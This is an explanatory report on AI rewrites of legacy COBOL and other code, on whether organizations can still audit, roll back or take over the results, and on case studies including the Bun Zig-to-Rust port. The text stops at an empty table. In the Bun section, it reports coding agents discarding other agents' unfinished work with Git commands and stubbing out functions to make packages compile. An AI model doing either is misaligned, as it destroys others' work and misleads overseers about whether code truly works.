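# Can organizations still understand or roll back legacy code rewritten by AI?

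## What is legacy code, and what does it mean to keep control of its replacement?

A legacy system is old software that an organization still depends on but finds hard to change, often because the people who wrote it have left. Banks, insurers, tax offices and benefit agencies run many such systems. Many are written in COBOL, a business programming language from 1959–60. Organizations now use AI models to rewrite this code, replacing it with new code that should do the same job, usually in a newer language such as Java. The rewrite is one part of a migration, which is the whole move to new code, data stores and machines.

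AI models have become good at translating legacy code. Smith (2026), in *OpenAI Puts COBOL Migration to the Test*, reported that OpenAI's newest models mostly pass the company's COBOL migration tests. However, Smith considers translation only half of the job and says the real test is preserving business logic, exact arithmetic and behaviour in production. Even if the translation succeeds, the organization may not control the new system. Control means that someone there can find out what the system does, go back to the old one if something goes wrong, and keep the new one running without the AI that wrote it.

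### COBOL on a mainframe

A mainframe is a large central computer for processing high volumes of transactions. A COBOL program on a mainframe describes its data field by field and lists the steps to perform on them. Each field has a fixed position. A customer record might use characters 1 to 10 for the account number, 11 to 40 for the name and 41 to 51 for the balance, and the program finds the balance by its position alone. Since dozens of programs may read the same records, programmers keep the layout in a shared file, called a copybook, and the compiler copies it into every program that refers to it. If someone widens the name by five characters, the team has to convert the stored data and recompile every program that reads them. Any program they miss will read the last five characters of the name as the start of the balance.

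Much of the work happens at night. During the day the system collects payments or claims, and after closing time a batch job sorts them, posts them to a master file, calculates interest and prints statements. A script in Job Control Language (JCL) sets the order of the steps and names the files that each step reads and writes. Some COBOL programs call one another directly, but many never do. Instead, one program writes a file and ends, and another opens that file hours later, perhaps for a different department. In newer software a programmer can usually use a tool to find every place that calls a given function. When programs are connected only through files, there is no call to find, and the link appears only in the file names and the data layout that both programs use.

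The US tax service, the IRS, has this problem on a national scale. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described a Treasury system of taxpayer data written in COBOL and assembly language. Many IRS processes depend on the system's output "directly or indirectly", according to the GAO passage quoted in *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems* by the National Taxpayers Union, an advocacy group. A team could translate every program in such a system correctly and still break a process that nobody had listed as depending on it. Nordqvist (2026) makes roughly this point in *COBOL still runs critical business systems*, calling the system harder to replace than the language.

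### Why organizations want to replace these systems, and why they wait

Staffing is the most pressing reason. For GAO's *Information Technology* (2025), auditors asked 24 federal agencies for the legacy systems most in need of modernization, received 69, and scored them on 16 attributes such as age, supplier support and security risk. The 11 worst-scoring systems were 23 to 60 years old, and eight used outdated languages. The two Treasury systems among them, aged 59 and 51, use COBOL and assembly language, and GAO found that fewer and fewer people have the skills to support either.

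Legacy systems are often expensive to maintain. US agencies typically report spending about 80 percent of a federal IT budget of more than $100 billion a year on operating and maintaining existing systems, though that figure covers all of them and not only the old ones. The UK government's *State of digital government review* (2025) reports that maintaining a legacy system often costs three to four times as much as maintaining a modern one, and gives the COBOL maintenance contracts of the British tax authority, HMRC, as an example. Legacy systems are also slow to change, and HMRC's COBOL systems need additional software before they can share data with newer ones.

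Yet replacement is slow. By February 2025, agencies had finished modernizing three of the ten systems that GAO singled out in 2019. This is partly because people who work with legacy systems tend to like them. *How do professionals perceive legacy systems and software modernization?* (2014), which checked its interviews against a survey of 198 respondents, found that practitioners value these systems highly and that the obstacles to replacing them are organizational as well as technical. Their preference is reasonable, because a program that has paid pensions correctly for thirty years has a record that a new program lacks, even if nobody can explain how the old one works.

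Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) found similar problems when it surveyed about 4,000 companies, of which 799 replied. METI's *DXの現在地とレガシーシステム脱却に向けて* (2025; roughly, "Where digital transformation stands, and the way out of legacy systems") says that companies struggled to move data out of overgrown systems that depended on one another. They also struggled with business departments that insisted on keeping every existing function, which is hard to do when no one has a list of those functions.

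### What people knew before AI arrived

Often no such list existed. METI found that 61 percent of the companies that use such software, as opposed to those that supply it, still had legacy systems. It treats being a "black box" as one of the defining marks of a legacy system, meaning that nobody has kept up the specifications and design documents, maintenance depends on particular individuals, and staff cannot quickly find the cause of a failure. By this definition, a mainframe system of any age isn't legacy if it is well documented and has a working maintenance team, and a system that has already left the mainframe can become legacy again. Translating COBOL into Java is therefore not enough to take a system out of the category.

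Some organizations don't even have an inventory of their legacy systems. The British review estimated that legacy technology made up 28 percent of central government systems in 2024, but about 15 percent of its survey respondents could not estimate how much they had. In its roadmap *Understanding our digital systems*, the UK government still planned to gather fuller data in autumn 2026 on where departments use legacy technology.

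*Spec2COBOLRot* (2026), a paper on generating realistic COBOL programs for research, describes how code gets into this state. Once orderly code accumulates decades of patches and emergency fixes, often with no matching change to the documentation, while the generation that built it retires. This happens at important institutions too. Euroclear, which keeps the records for €41 trillion of assets, was testing AI in 2025 to help create a record of how its own code works, according to Insurance Journal's *The Race to Fix Aging Computer Systems Heats Up With AI’s Help* (2025).

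People who work with a legacy system can disagree about what it already does. *When Stakeholder-centric Requirements Engineering is Not Enough* (Karper, Tamburri and colleagues, 2026) describes a multinational energy company that wanted to replace the old applications that check emissions and production data for its official reports. The researchers worked with 14 stakeholders, including users, managers, architects and the manager of the old systems, and drew up 105 requirements for the new system from interviews and a workshop. They then asked stakeholders whether they understood each requirement, whether it met a need, and whether the current systems already covered it. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.94 for whether the requirements were understandable and 0.90 for whether they met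 a need, but 0.45 for whether the current systems already covered them. On that last question, stakeholders did not all give the same answer for any requirement.

Some of that spread may reflect differences between offices rather than ignorance, since the company's national offices had used different applications and a function could exist in one country but not in another. But any replacement project would have had to ask these same people, who could agree on what they wanted but not on what they already had.

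AI can help document legacy code, as it did at APIS IT, a public provider of IT services to the Croatian government. APIS IT was running a 20-year-old transaction system and batch jobs from the early 1990s, written in JCL and the old mainframe language PL/I. Both had little or no documentation and depended on what staff happened to know. IBM's *Unravelling the past, rebuilding the future, with Bob* (2026) recounts how APIS IT gave the code to an early version of Bob, IBM's coding agent (an AI model that edits files, runs tools and tests, and repeats until a task is done). Bob analysed more than 36 jobs and a PL/I application and wrote documentation in Croatian, which the operators checked and judged fully accurate.

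IBM sells Bob and does not explain how the operators did the checking, so I would treat the perfect score with some caution but not dismiss it.

The operators could check the documentation because they still knew the jobs. After a few retirements, no one left would have known enough to check it. Operators know best what a job does when it runs, which is different from knowing why a rule exists.

### Naur's argument that a program is also a theory

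The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that documents fall short because the main product of programming is the understanding that programmers build up while they work, and the program text is secondary. He called this understanding a theory, borrowing the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In Ryle's sense, someone who has a theory can do a thing well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

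According to Naur, a programmer who has the theory of a program can do three things that go beyond anything in the documents. The programmer can explain how each part of the program corresponds to something in the world, say why each part is the way it is, and tell where a requested change belongs by seeing how it resembles what the program already does. Naur thought no set of rules could replace this last ability, because it rests on recognizing similarities, much as people recognize a face or a tune without being able to state the criteria.

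The main evidence is a story about a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. Group A had written a good compiler, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group A gave them the full annotated text, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice. Group B was motivated and had read the material, but in several major cases it proposed patches that ignored facilities already built into the compiler and discussed at length in the documentation. Group A spotted the problems at once and offered simple solutions within the existing design. Other programmers later took over the compiler without group A's guidance. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but unstructured additions had made that structure useless.

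Naur therefore called a program alive while a team that has its theory controls the changes to it, and dead once that team dissolves. A dead program may keep running and producing useful results, and its death shows only when someone asks for a change that nobody can make intelligently. Many COBOL systems fit this description well. Naur held that reviving a program from its documentation alone is "strictly impossible".

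Naur's evidence does not show that documents can never be enough. He offers a couple of cases, drawn from experience or from people directly involved, and no measurements. In the compiler case, good documents were not enough for one capable team. Naur also concedes that new teams nearly always inherit some of the old theory, and that revival is then possible but difficult, with a risk that the new theory will not match the program text. It is hard to dispute the more modest claim that people who did not build a system, and cannot talk to those who did, will misjudge changes to it more often, even with the documents.

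Naur advised throwing a dead program away and letting a new team solve the problem afresh. He assumed that people would write the replacement and build a theory of it as they went. When an AI model writes it instead, the organization gets the new code, but its people may have learned very little. In February 2026, Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, applied Naur's argument to AI-written code, adding that a program's theory is usually scattered in fragments across many developers' minds. Some writers use the term "comprehension debt" for the resulting gap between the code an organization runs and the code its people understand well enough to change safely.

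Even when the theory of a program was lost decades ago, an AI rewrite can make the surviving fragments useless. These fragments are knowledge about the old code, such as which job to restart first after a failure or which odd-looking line is there because of a court ruling. If the rewrite reorganizes the program, that line may no longer have an obvious counterpart.

### Audit, rollback and takeover

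Keeping control of a rewritten system means being able to audit it, roll it back and take it over. To audit it, people must be able to establish what the system does in a given case and why, for instance which rule determined a particular pension and where that rule came from. To roll it back, the organization must be able to return to the old system, with correct data, after the new one has been in use. To take it over, people or another supplier must be able to maintain the system without the AI that wrote it. An organization can have any of these abilities without the others.

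A bank might replace a single COBOL program that calculates interest. The new program reads and writes the same files in the same layout, and a nightly script specifies which of the two programs to run. An operator can switch back by editing one line of that script, even if nobody at the bank can explain how the new program rounds fractions of a cent.

An insurer might be in the opposite position. Its staff have traced every rule into the new code and can answer any question a regulator asks. But cutover, when the new system's results became the ones that count, was six months ago, and the new database now holds policies with options that the old record layout has no field for. The old program cannot process those policies, so the insurer cannot simply switch back to it.

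Or imagine a pension agency that can trace every payment and keeps its old system ready to run with up-to-date data. Every change to the new code goes through one supplier's coding agent, which relies on instructions and tests that the supplier keeps private. Nobody on the agency's staff could build and release a new version without that tool. If the supplier closes the service, the agency can still explain how the new system works and can return to the old one, but it can't change the new one.

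In each case, the replacement should be compared with the old system, which was often already in poor shape. The energy company's staff could not have given an auditor a consistent account of their existing applications. Many organizations also already relied on outsiders. METI describes many Japanese companies as leaving their IT entirely to suppliers, and the British public sector spent 55 percent of its 2023 technology budget on contractors, managed service providers and consultants. An organization that comes to depend on an AI supplier may only be replacing one dependence with another, and it should then compare how easily it could leave each one.

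Rollback differs from the other two because organizations need it only when they replace a system. It also means returning to a system that the organization wanted to leave, quite possibly because it could no longer find people to run it. Retirements can therefore make rollback impossible even if the old code and data remain intact. Organizations don't always plan fully for what will happen to the old system. Of the 11 US systems that GAO ranked as most in need of modernization, only three had plans that fully covered this. Modernization was reportedly already under way for seven of the other eight.

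## How does AI rewrite a large legacy system?

Whether an organization can later audit, roll back or take over a rewritten system depends largely on what its people decide during the rewrite and which records they keep. The AI model does only part of the work. Conventional software compiles the new code and runs the tests, and people decide what to rewrite, which design to accept and when to release the new system. The usual steps are mapping the old system, translating the code, testing it and deploying it, though teams often repeat or merge them.

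### Mapping the old system and choosing what to rewrite

The team first finds out which parts of the old system depend on which others. IBM's watsonx Code Assistant for Z, a tool for modernizing mainframe programs, uses conventional analysis software to map the calls between programs. Anthropic's *COBOL Modernization with AI* (2026) describes giving the whole codebase to Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which also traces data that programs share through files and databases. A search for calls would miss these connections.

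Even a complete map of the source code doesn't show which programs are still in use. *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at the financial data company added logs from live systems. The logs showed which scripts ran and which versions of other software they loaded, information that wasn't in the source code. People decide how far to follow the connections and which ones matter. The resulting record is a dependency map, which may be useful to an organization that never had an inventory, even if the rewrite goes no further.

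The team also needs to extract the business rules, or what the organization wants the program to do, such as stopping a benefit when the recipient reaches a certain age. A model can read the code and write these rules in plain language or as a design. Morgan Stanley's in-house tool, DevGen.AI, turns old code into a design that developers then move to a newer architecture, CIO Dive reports.

The code shows what the program does but often not why. Suppose the model finds that a program adds a day's interest to accounts opened before 1987. Someone has to decide whether this is a legal obligation or an old mistake. Anthropic leaves questions of regulation and business priorities to the organization's COBOL engineers. This step produces a list of rules, which is much more useful to an auditor if each rule is listed with the lines of old code it came from and the person who confirmed it.

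Then the team divides the work into units small enough to translate and check separately. In IBM's tool, the user picks a function, such as registering a new customer, and the tool collects the statements that belong to it. The user decides whether to leave that function in COBOL or move it to Java.

Engineers also have to connect rewritten units to code that hasn't been rewritten yet. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa et al., 2025) describes a project to replace an old date and time library. Engineers grouped files that depended on one another, translated each group together, and added conversion functions where new code met old code. Without a record of which files were translated together and in what order, a later maintainer may not know why the conversion functions exist or whether it is safe to delete them.

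### Translating one COBOL paragraph

*Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (Froimovich, Gal and colleagues, 2025) describes a single translation through IBM's tool. The tool first analyses the whole COBOL program and proposes a set of Java classes. Each class groups some data with the methods (named procedures) that work on it. A developer reviews this design and can change it. Once the developer accepts it, the tool writes class files with a heading for every method but no code inside.

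The developer then goes through the methods one at a time. Each method replaces a COBOL paragraph, a named block of statements. The developer looks at the paragraph, requests a translation, edits it if necessary, and approves it before it goes into the class file.

The example paragraph comes from a demonstration insurance application. It writes customer data to a file called KSDSCUST through CICS, IBM's transaction-processing software. If the write fails, it sets a return code of 80, runs another paragraph that writes an error message, and stops the program with the code LGV0. The language model receives this paragraph together with a map from the design phase, which includes these entries:

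| In the COBOL program | In the Java program |
|---|---|
| WS-RESP2 | the local variable wsResp2 |
| CA-CUSTOMER-NUM | dfhcommarea.getCaCustomerNum() to read it, dfhcommarea.setCaCustomerNum(val) to change it |
| CA-RETURN-CODE | dfhcommarea.getCaReturnCode() to read it, dfhcommarea.setCaReturnCode(val) to change it |
| WRITE-ERROR-MESSAGE | the method mainlineWriteErrorMessage(dfhcommarea, wsResp, wsResp2) |

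The customer number and return code belong to a record that CICS programs use to pass data to one another. In Java, that record becomes its own class, and other code reads and changes its fields through methods.

The Java method does the same things in the same order, but the code looks different. The COBOL program checks a status variable after the write, whereas a failed write in Java raises an exception that moves execution to a separate block of error-handling code. The Java version also needs several lines to set up the file and its text encoding, which the COBOL statement did automatically. A programmer looking for the old status check wouldn't find it, but could use the map to find the variable that now holds the error code.

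To show how IBM checks such translations, Froimovich and colleagues planted three faults in the method, which is about twenty lines long. The altered method used the wrong name for the customer number, caught the wrong type of exception, and passed a wrong value to the command that stops the program. Neither of the two checks found all three faults. Software that compared the Java code with the COBOL code and the map found the wrong name and the wrong value but missed the exception type. A second language model, used as a judge, found only the exception type. It also reported a problem that did not exist and rated the translation 5 out of 7, meaning mostly accurate with minor errors.

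Small error rates also add up. If a model translates each paragraph correctly 90 percent of the time and errors are independent, it will get a whole ten-paragraph program right about 35 percent of the time (0.9^10). In 2025, IBM's tool could not yet translate full programs without errors. OpenAI's COBOL tests suggest that newer models are better, but large programs remain difficult for the same reason. At 99 percent accuracy per paragraph, a 200-paragraph program would be fully correct only about 13 percent of the time before repairs.

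With the accepted design and the map, an auditor can trace a Java method back to the COBOL paragraph it replaced, so these are the records to keep from this step. They stay useful only if the organization stores them with the code and updates them whenever someone renames or splits a method.

### Repairing, testing, reviewing and releasing the code

New code often fails to compile at first. The compiler lists the errors, and a model or coding agent fixes them and tries again. Anthropic (2026) describes a large-scale version of this process, based on two rewrites by its staff. Jarred Sumner moved Bun, a widely used developer tool, from the language Zig to Rust. Mike Krieger moved an internal Python tool to 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend.

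In Anthropic's process, people and agents write a rulebook before the main translation starts. The translating agents follow it and mark any line they are unsure of with a comment explaining why. Other agents review the translations and cite the rule behind each objection. If they keep finding the same mistake, someone corrects the rulebook and the agents regenerate the affected files instead of patching them one by one. Maintainers can then trace a pattern that recurs across many files to one written rule. The rulebook explains less of the code written once the program starts to compile and run, because agents then patch many failures individually.

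Code that compiles can still calculate the wrong pension, so the team needs tests that run on both the old program and the new one. Anthropic advises also running the tests on deliberately broken code to check that they catch faults. Krieger compared the two versions of his tool on seven realistic scenarios and treated every difference as a bug. Claude then wrote more tests, and over four nights it ran them and fixed what failed.

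People have to choose which scenarios to test and judge whether the tests are sufficient. Treating every difference between the old and new programs' behavior as a bug is a sensible default, but it carries old mistakes into the new program unless someone decides to correct them. The tests and their results record only what the team checked, so they don't show how the new program behaves in other cases.

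Organizations differ most in how they handle human review. At Google, developers inspect the changes before sending them to the code's owners. One project updated 5,359 test files to a newer testing library in three months, modifying more than 149,000 lines. Nikolov and colleagues say that review speed was the bottleneck and that the team limited how many changes it generated each week. Anthropic advises people to review the agents' results for patterns and let the agents handle individual failures.

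Anthropic's process is faster, but nobody may have read some lines of the new program. If a line of rewritten code causes trouble at Google, the company can look up who approved the change. An organization that followed Anthropic's process would have to rely on the rulebook, the reviewing agents' objections and the test results, if it had saved them.

Deployment is still mostly manual. People decide which users or accounts to move first, how long to run the old and new code side by side, and when to switch over completely. They should keep a log of which version handled which transactions, because later corrections may depend on it.

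Some organizations also keep the prompts they give the model. Spotify stores its migration prompts in Git, a system that saves every version of a file, according to Anthropic's *Spotify cuts migration time by 90% with Claude Agent SDK*. Old prompts show what engineers asked for, but rerunning them may not recreate the code, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

### Results at Google and Bloomberg

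*Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the narrow, tedious job of changing identification numbers (IDs) from 32-bit to 64-bit integers. A signed 32-bit integer can't go above 2,147,483,647, and Google's advertising business expected some of its IDs to reach that limit. Programmers have to change the type in more than one place because the ID passes through other files, tests and database queries. Google developers took about two years to migrate one ID by hand.

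The automated system ran every night. It searched Google's code for references to an ID, then for references to those references, up to five steps from the ID. It sorted the results and gave the model each file with the lines that probably needed changing. The model was an older version of Gemini that Google had trained further on its own code. Software discarded any result that only changed the spacing, did not compile or failed its tests. Developers made the remaining changes by hand, inspected everything, and sent the changes to the code's owners for approval.

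Over twelve months, three developers migrated 39 IDs with 595 code changes. The model generated 74.45 percent of these changes, of which developers edited 229 and left 214 as they were. Developers wrote the other 152 themselves. Measured by characters edited, the model's share was 69.46 percent.

The developers estimated that the system cut the total time by 50 percent compared with earlier manual migrations. Nobody timed the work, and the same developers had given feedback during the system's development, so the figure is an informed guess. The model sometimes only reformatted a file or added comments, and it could not process overly long files. The system also did not help teams release the changes. This mattered most for the two largest IDs, which accounted for half of all edited characters, because teams had to release those changes slowly while watching for problems.

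Bloomberg started later, with newer models, and found that most of the delay now came after the model had finished. Corchero and colleagues describe two Bloomberg campaigns covering about 8,600 code repositories (collections of files that a team manages together). One moved C++ projects from an in-house build tool to CMake, a standard one. The other repackaged Python programs so that each included the software it needed instead of relying on a shared installation.

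In both campaigns, rule-based software sorted the repositories, collected background information and checked the results, and the model did a limited task in between. The engineers had tried letting a model do the sorting, but it put the same package in different categories on different runs. They gave the model more to do as models improved, but never let it check the results.

For C++, the model copied the relevant settings from the old build file into a fixed format, and a template used them to produce the new file. If the template had an error, the engineers could correct it for every repository with a single fix. The pipeline then built each project and ran its tests before anyone saw the change.

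The Python programs varied too much for templates, so the model wrote those changes itself. The checks could not show whether a program would work in production. For example, a program that uses the PIL module needs the pillow package. If the new configuration named the wrong package, the change could pass every check and the program would fail only when it ran.

The system sent each change to the team that owned the code. These were the outcomes on 30 June 2026, when every proposal was at least two months old:

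| | C++ build files | Python packaging |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes | 2,039 | 294 |
| Accepted | 698 (34.2%) | 31 (10.5%) |
| Rejected | 165 (8.1%) | 64 (21.8%) |
| No decision | 1,176 (57.7%) | 199 (67.7%) |

A low acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean the code was bad. These migrations had no deadline, and most of the unaccepted changes got no answer. Corchero and colleagues followed up on 51 repositories whose owners had rejected the Python change. They found that 34 of the teams had later done the migration themselves, and 14 of those had reused most of the generated code.

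The Python owners had good reason to hesitate, though, because they would have been the first to find out whether the change worked. Corchero and colleagues think this explains much of the gap between the campaigns. They also note that the C++ projects were more alike and that a part-time engineer helped review them, so the study can't separate the causes.

The Google and Bloomberg projects were easier than rewriting a COBOL system. Google changed the size of a number while keeping the code in its existing languages, and Bloomberg changed how programs are built and packaged but not what they do. Both could also send each change to a team that owned the code. A bank with undocumented batch jobs may have no such team and few tests, so checking and accepting changes will probably take an even larger share of the work.

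### Keeping the old structure or designing a new one

Early in a rewrite, the organization has to choose between a port, which keeps the old files, functions and order, and a restructuring, which reorganizes the program into a new design. Sumner's rewrite of Bun was a port, and Krieger's rewrite was a restructuring.

The choice between a port and a restructuring affects how the team works from the start. For a port, the rulebook consists mainly of lookup tables from the old language to the new one. Sumner tested his by having one agent translate three files with the rulebook and another translate the same files as a senior Rust engineer would. A third agent compared the results and proposed new rules. This works because two ports of the same file can be compared line by line. For a restructuring, the rulebook is a design document, and two good designs may have little in common. Krieger had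 agents criticize the design, then ran the whole migration repeatedly, revising the rules between runs and discarding the output of the first two.

A port is easier to trace than a restructuring because an auditor can open the old and new files side by side, and a maintainer who suspects an error in a payment can check how the old program handled it. After a restructuring, the code from one COBOL paragraph may be spread over several classes, or one method may replace five paragraphs that did nearly the same calculation. People can then trace a rule only if someone recorded where each piece went. IBM's tool is a compromise, since it designs new classes but still turns each selected paragraph into one method.

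A port also helps people who know the old system. If they remember that two steps must run in a certain order, they can find those steps in the new code. A restructuring removes much of this familiar structure just when the organization most needs its experienced staff to spot mistakes.

Newcomers are usually better off with restructured code than with a line-by-line translation. Programmers call the output of line-by-line translation "JOBOL", meaning COBOL written in Java syntax. A Java programmer can read each statement but still has to learn why a COBOL programmer would have arranged the program that way. An organization that left COBOL because it could not hire people may therefore find its new Java system hard to staff too. Restructuring helps only if the new design is good and somebody can explain it.

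These effects follow from how the two methods work, but neither Anthropic nor IBM measured them. An organization that still has experienced staff could reasonably port first and restructure later, in small steps. It would do some of the work twice, but it could tell a translation error from a deliberate design change. If everyone who knew the old system has left, a port would help the staff less, though auditors would still find it easier to follow than a restructured system.

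The supplier's tool may also limit the choice of design. Matt Brasier, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told CIO Dive that IBM's tools move customers to IBM's newer Java-based systems and that Amazon's tools move them to Amazon's cloud services. Many organizations want to move to other systems.

### How far adoption has gone

Organizations have already used AI to modernize very large amounts of legacy code. CIO Dive reports that Toyota Motor North America used Amazon's AWS Transform to convert more than 40 million lines of COBOL to Java. Morgan Stanley has modernized more than 17 million lines of COBOL and other older code and says this saved over a million hours of manual coding. These figures don't measure how much of the new code has replaced the old in daily use, or how well staff understand it.

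Brazil's largest bank, Itaú Unibanco, says that AI cut the migration time for its mainframe batch systems by up to 70 percent, according to PYMNTS's *2 Engineers, Unlimited Tokens and Cisco’s 98% Rewrite* (2026). That figure is the best case, and the average may be much lower. The bank ran every rule that AI extracted through a validation framework, and it says the generated code passed security and quality checks on the first attempt. Itaú is still migrating, and a case study by its supplier Datadog gives 2028 as the target for moving fully to the cloud.

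Investors reacted before there were many results to judge. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that teams using AI could modernize COBOL code "in quarters instead of years". The post names no customer that had done so. IBM's shares fell 13.2 percent that day, their steepest drop since October 2000 (Daily Sabah, *IBM shares slump most since 2000 amid Anthropic AI tool shock*, 2026). Their fall for February was 27 percent (Vlastelica, *IBM Sinks Most Since 2000 as Anthropic Touts COBOL Modernization*, 2026), so they had been sliding before the announcement.

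Fortune (2026) called the reaction a panic and noted that IBM had long sold AI tools for the same job. In *Lost in Translation*, published the day of the announcement, IBM's Rob Thomas (2026) argued that translating code is different from modernizing a platform, and that companies get into trouble over the work that modernizing requires beyond translation. IBM has an interest in that argument, but the long list of steps around translation supports it. The share price reflects what investors expected AI to do to IBM's business and is not evidence that the rewrites work.

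The president of Cisco, which makes networking equipment, gave a 27-year-old engineer an unlimited budget for AI use to test whether a team of two can refactor 98 percent of the company's legacy code within 24 months. Royle (2026) reported the plan in *Cisco chief found a 27-year-old ex-founder ‘buried away in the organization’* on 30 October 2026, so it is too early for a result. If the team succeeds, only two people will have supervised the refactoring of nearly all of Cisco's legacy code.

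Gartner (2026) forecasts that more than 70 percent of mainframe exit projects begun in 2026 will fail to produce the intended benefits, because organizations overestimate what generative AI tools can do. A project could deliver a working system and still miss its savings target, a distinction lost in some news coverage, which says only that the projects "will fail". Gartner's announcement includes no data to support the figure, and most of these projects have not run long enough to test it.

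Gartner expects many customers to do better by using AI to modernize their programs on the mainframe. Brasier says many organizations already use AI to document COBOL applications and build test cases, neither of which requires replacing the old system.

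## What did the eleven-day rewrite of Bun show?

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. It also installs packages, bundles code and runs tests. People download it more than 22 million times a month. Starting in 2021, Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig in about a year. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Claude Code runs on it. In May 2026, up to 64 of Anthropic's agents at a time translated Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust while Sumner supervised.

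Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) is an unusually full account of the work, including the mistakes. Sumner works for Anthropic, which sells the model that wrote the code, and most of the figures for the port come from this one post.

Bun was five years old and still had its original author, so it was not a legacy system in METI's sense. It was closer to a best case for an AI rewrite.

### Why Sumner left Zig

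Sumner's main complaint was memory errors. Zig programmers have to write the instructions that release memory a program no longer needs. If they forget one, the program slowly uses up memory. If the program releases the same memory twice, or uses memory it has already released, it may crash or corrupt data. Such errors were common in Bun because it has to combine Zig's manual memory management with a JavaScript engine that cleans up its own objects automatically.

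The Rust compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory. It automatically adds most of the code that frees memory and rejects many programs that would use memory after freeing it. Sumner had considered strict coding rules for the Zig version instead, but reviewers would have had to enforce them by hand.

He estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would need a year to port it by hand, with no bug fixes or new features in the meantime. He says the team would never have done that, so the realistic alternative was to keep fixing memory errors one at a time.

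### How the agents translated the code

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how patterns in Bun's Zig code should look in Rust. Gergely reports in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, an issue of the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, that this discussion produced the port's rulebook, a guide of about 600 lines. One rule banned several popular Rust libraries because Bun has its own way of scheduling work. Another required agents to leave a note wherever they rearranged code to satisfy the Rust compiler, so that people comparing the two versions later would know why they differed.

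Agents also went through every data structure in the program and recorded in a table how long each field's memory had to stay valid. Rust needs this information, and in the Zig version much of it had existed only in the programmers' heads. Other agents checked the table, and Sumner read it too.

After the three-file trial of the rulebook, Sumner set the agents to work on all 1,448 Zig files. The agents shared one copy of the code, and within two minutes some were using Git commands that set aside or discarded the others' unfinished work. Sumner banned those commands and divided the agents among four copies. At the peak they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, though none of it worked yet.

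Two agents reviewed each change. Sumner thinks an agent that has just written code is biased towards accepting it, as a human author might be, so the reviewers worked in separate sessions. He says they saw only the change, without the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume the change was wrong.

In one case, the new code called an outside library to close a connection to another process. The library closes the connection a moment after the call, but by then Rust's automatic cleanup, the feature that had made Rust attractive, would already have released the memory involved. The library would then have released it again. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewing agent caught the error.

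A reviewer that sees only the new code can find errors that would stop it from working, but it needs the old code to tell whether the program's behavior has changed. The reviewers in the three-file trial had the old code, and Sumner says he later checked that reviewing agents were catching differences between the Zig and Rust versions.

### From 16,000 compiler errors to passing tests

The first complete translation did not compile. The Zig program had compiled as a single unit, but Sumner wanted the Rust version split into about 100 packages so that it would compile faster. Many of these packages had circular dependencies. After agents removed them, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors.

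The system turned the compiler errors into a work queue by running the compiler once for each package and sorting the errors by file. One agent fixed them, two reviewed the fixes, and another applied the corrections. At first, some agents got packages to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty stand-ins, or wrote long comments defending a workaround. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and says both habits stopped within hours.

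The next step was to run Bun's own tests. They are written in TypeScript, so they check what Bun does from the outside and can run on either version. The Linux suite had 60,624 tests, which made almost 1.4 million individual checks. When the port first ran on Bun's automated test system, 972 test files failed. Two days later the number was down to 23, and agents worked through the rest.

On 9 May, Sumner still saw a "very high chance this gets thrown out", according to devtake, a software news site. On 14 May, all the tests passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and the team had not deleted any tests to get that result. Sumner checked that none had been skipped, tried some commands himself, and merged the Rust code into Bun's main version.

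The model use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, excluding Sumner's time and any work after the merge. Bun's users waited longer than eleven days for a stable version of the rewrite. The last stable Zig release, version 1.3.14, came out on 12 May, and the first stable Rust release followed 100 days later. In between, users could install a test version, known as a canary.

### What the port fixed and what it broke

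By 8 July, Sumner counted 128 bugs that occurred in version 1.3.14 but not in the Rust version. The most striking was a memory leak. After bundling the same project 2,000 times, the old version was using 6,745 MB of memory and the new one 609 MB. Typical workloads also ran 2 to 5 percent faster.

Rust accounts for only part of the gains, because the team kept improving the program after the merge. Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, argues that much of the work that shrank Bun's program file had nothing to do with the language, and that Zig already supported the optimization behind the speed gain. Sumner does list some of the size reductions separately from the port.

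The new code also contains about 13,000 uses of the keyword "unsafe", which marks places where Rust allows operations that the compiler cannot check for safety, so the programmer has to check them. These places cover about 27,000 of 780,000 lines. Most are a single line, such as a call to a C library. Bun will always need some because its JavaScript engine is written in C++, but Sumner expects the number to fall as the team reorganizes the code.

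The port is known to have broken 19 things that had worked before, and the team had fixed them all by July. Most of these regressions came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently.

One of these involved Bun's development server, which updates a web page while a programmer edits the code. The server keeps a graph of the files that the page uses. For pages built with React, a popular JavaScript library, it has to add a helper file to the graph at an expected position. The Zig code did this inside an assertion, which is a check that stops the program if something is not as the programmer expected. In simplified form, the two versions were:

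| Language | Code |
|---|---|
| Zig | `assert(insertStale(file) == expected_position)` |
| Rust | `debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected_position)` |

In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program has to work out what is inside the brackets before calling it, and always inserts the file. Rust's `debug_assert!` is an instruction to the compiler to include the line only in debug builds, which programmers use for testing. In release builds, which users receive, the compiler leaves out the whole line to save time, including the insertion.

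The Rust version therefore worked in debug builds, but in release builds some React pages failed to update and showed an error about a missing property. An auditor comparing the two lines would probably have approved the translation. To catch the mistake, they would have needed to know how each language handles assertions in a release build, or to have a test that covered this case in a release build.

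Other regressions had different causes:

| Part of Bun | Zig version | First Rust version | What users saw |
|---|---|---|---|
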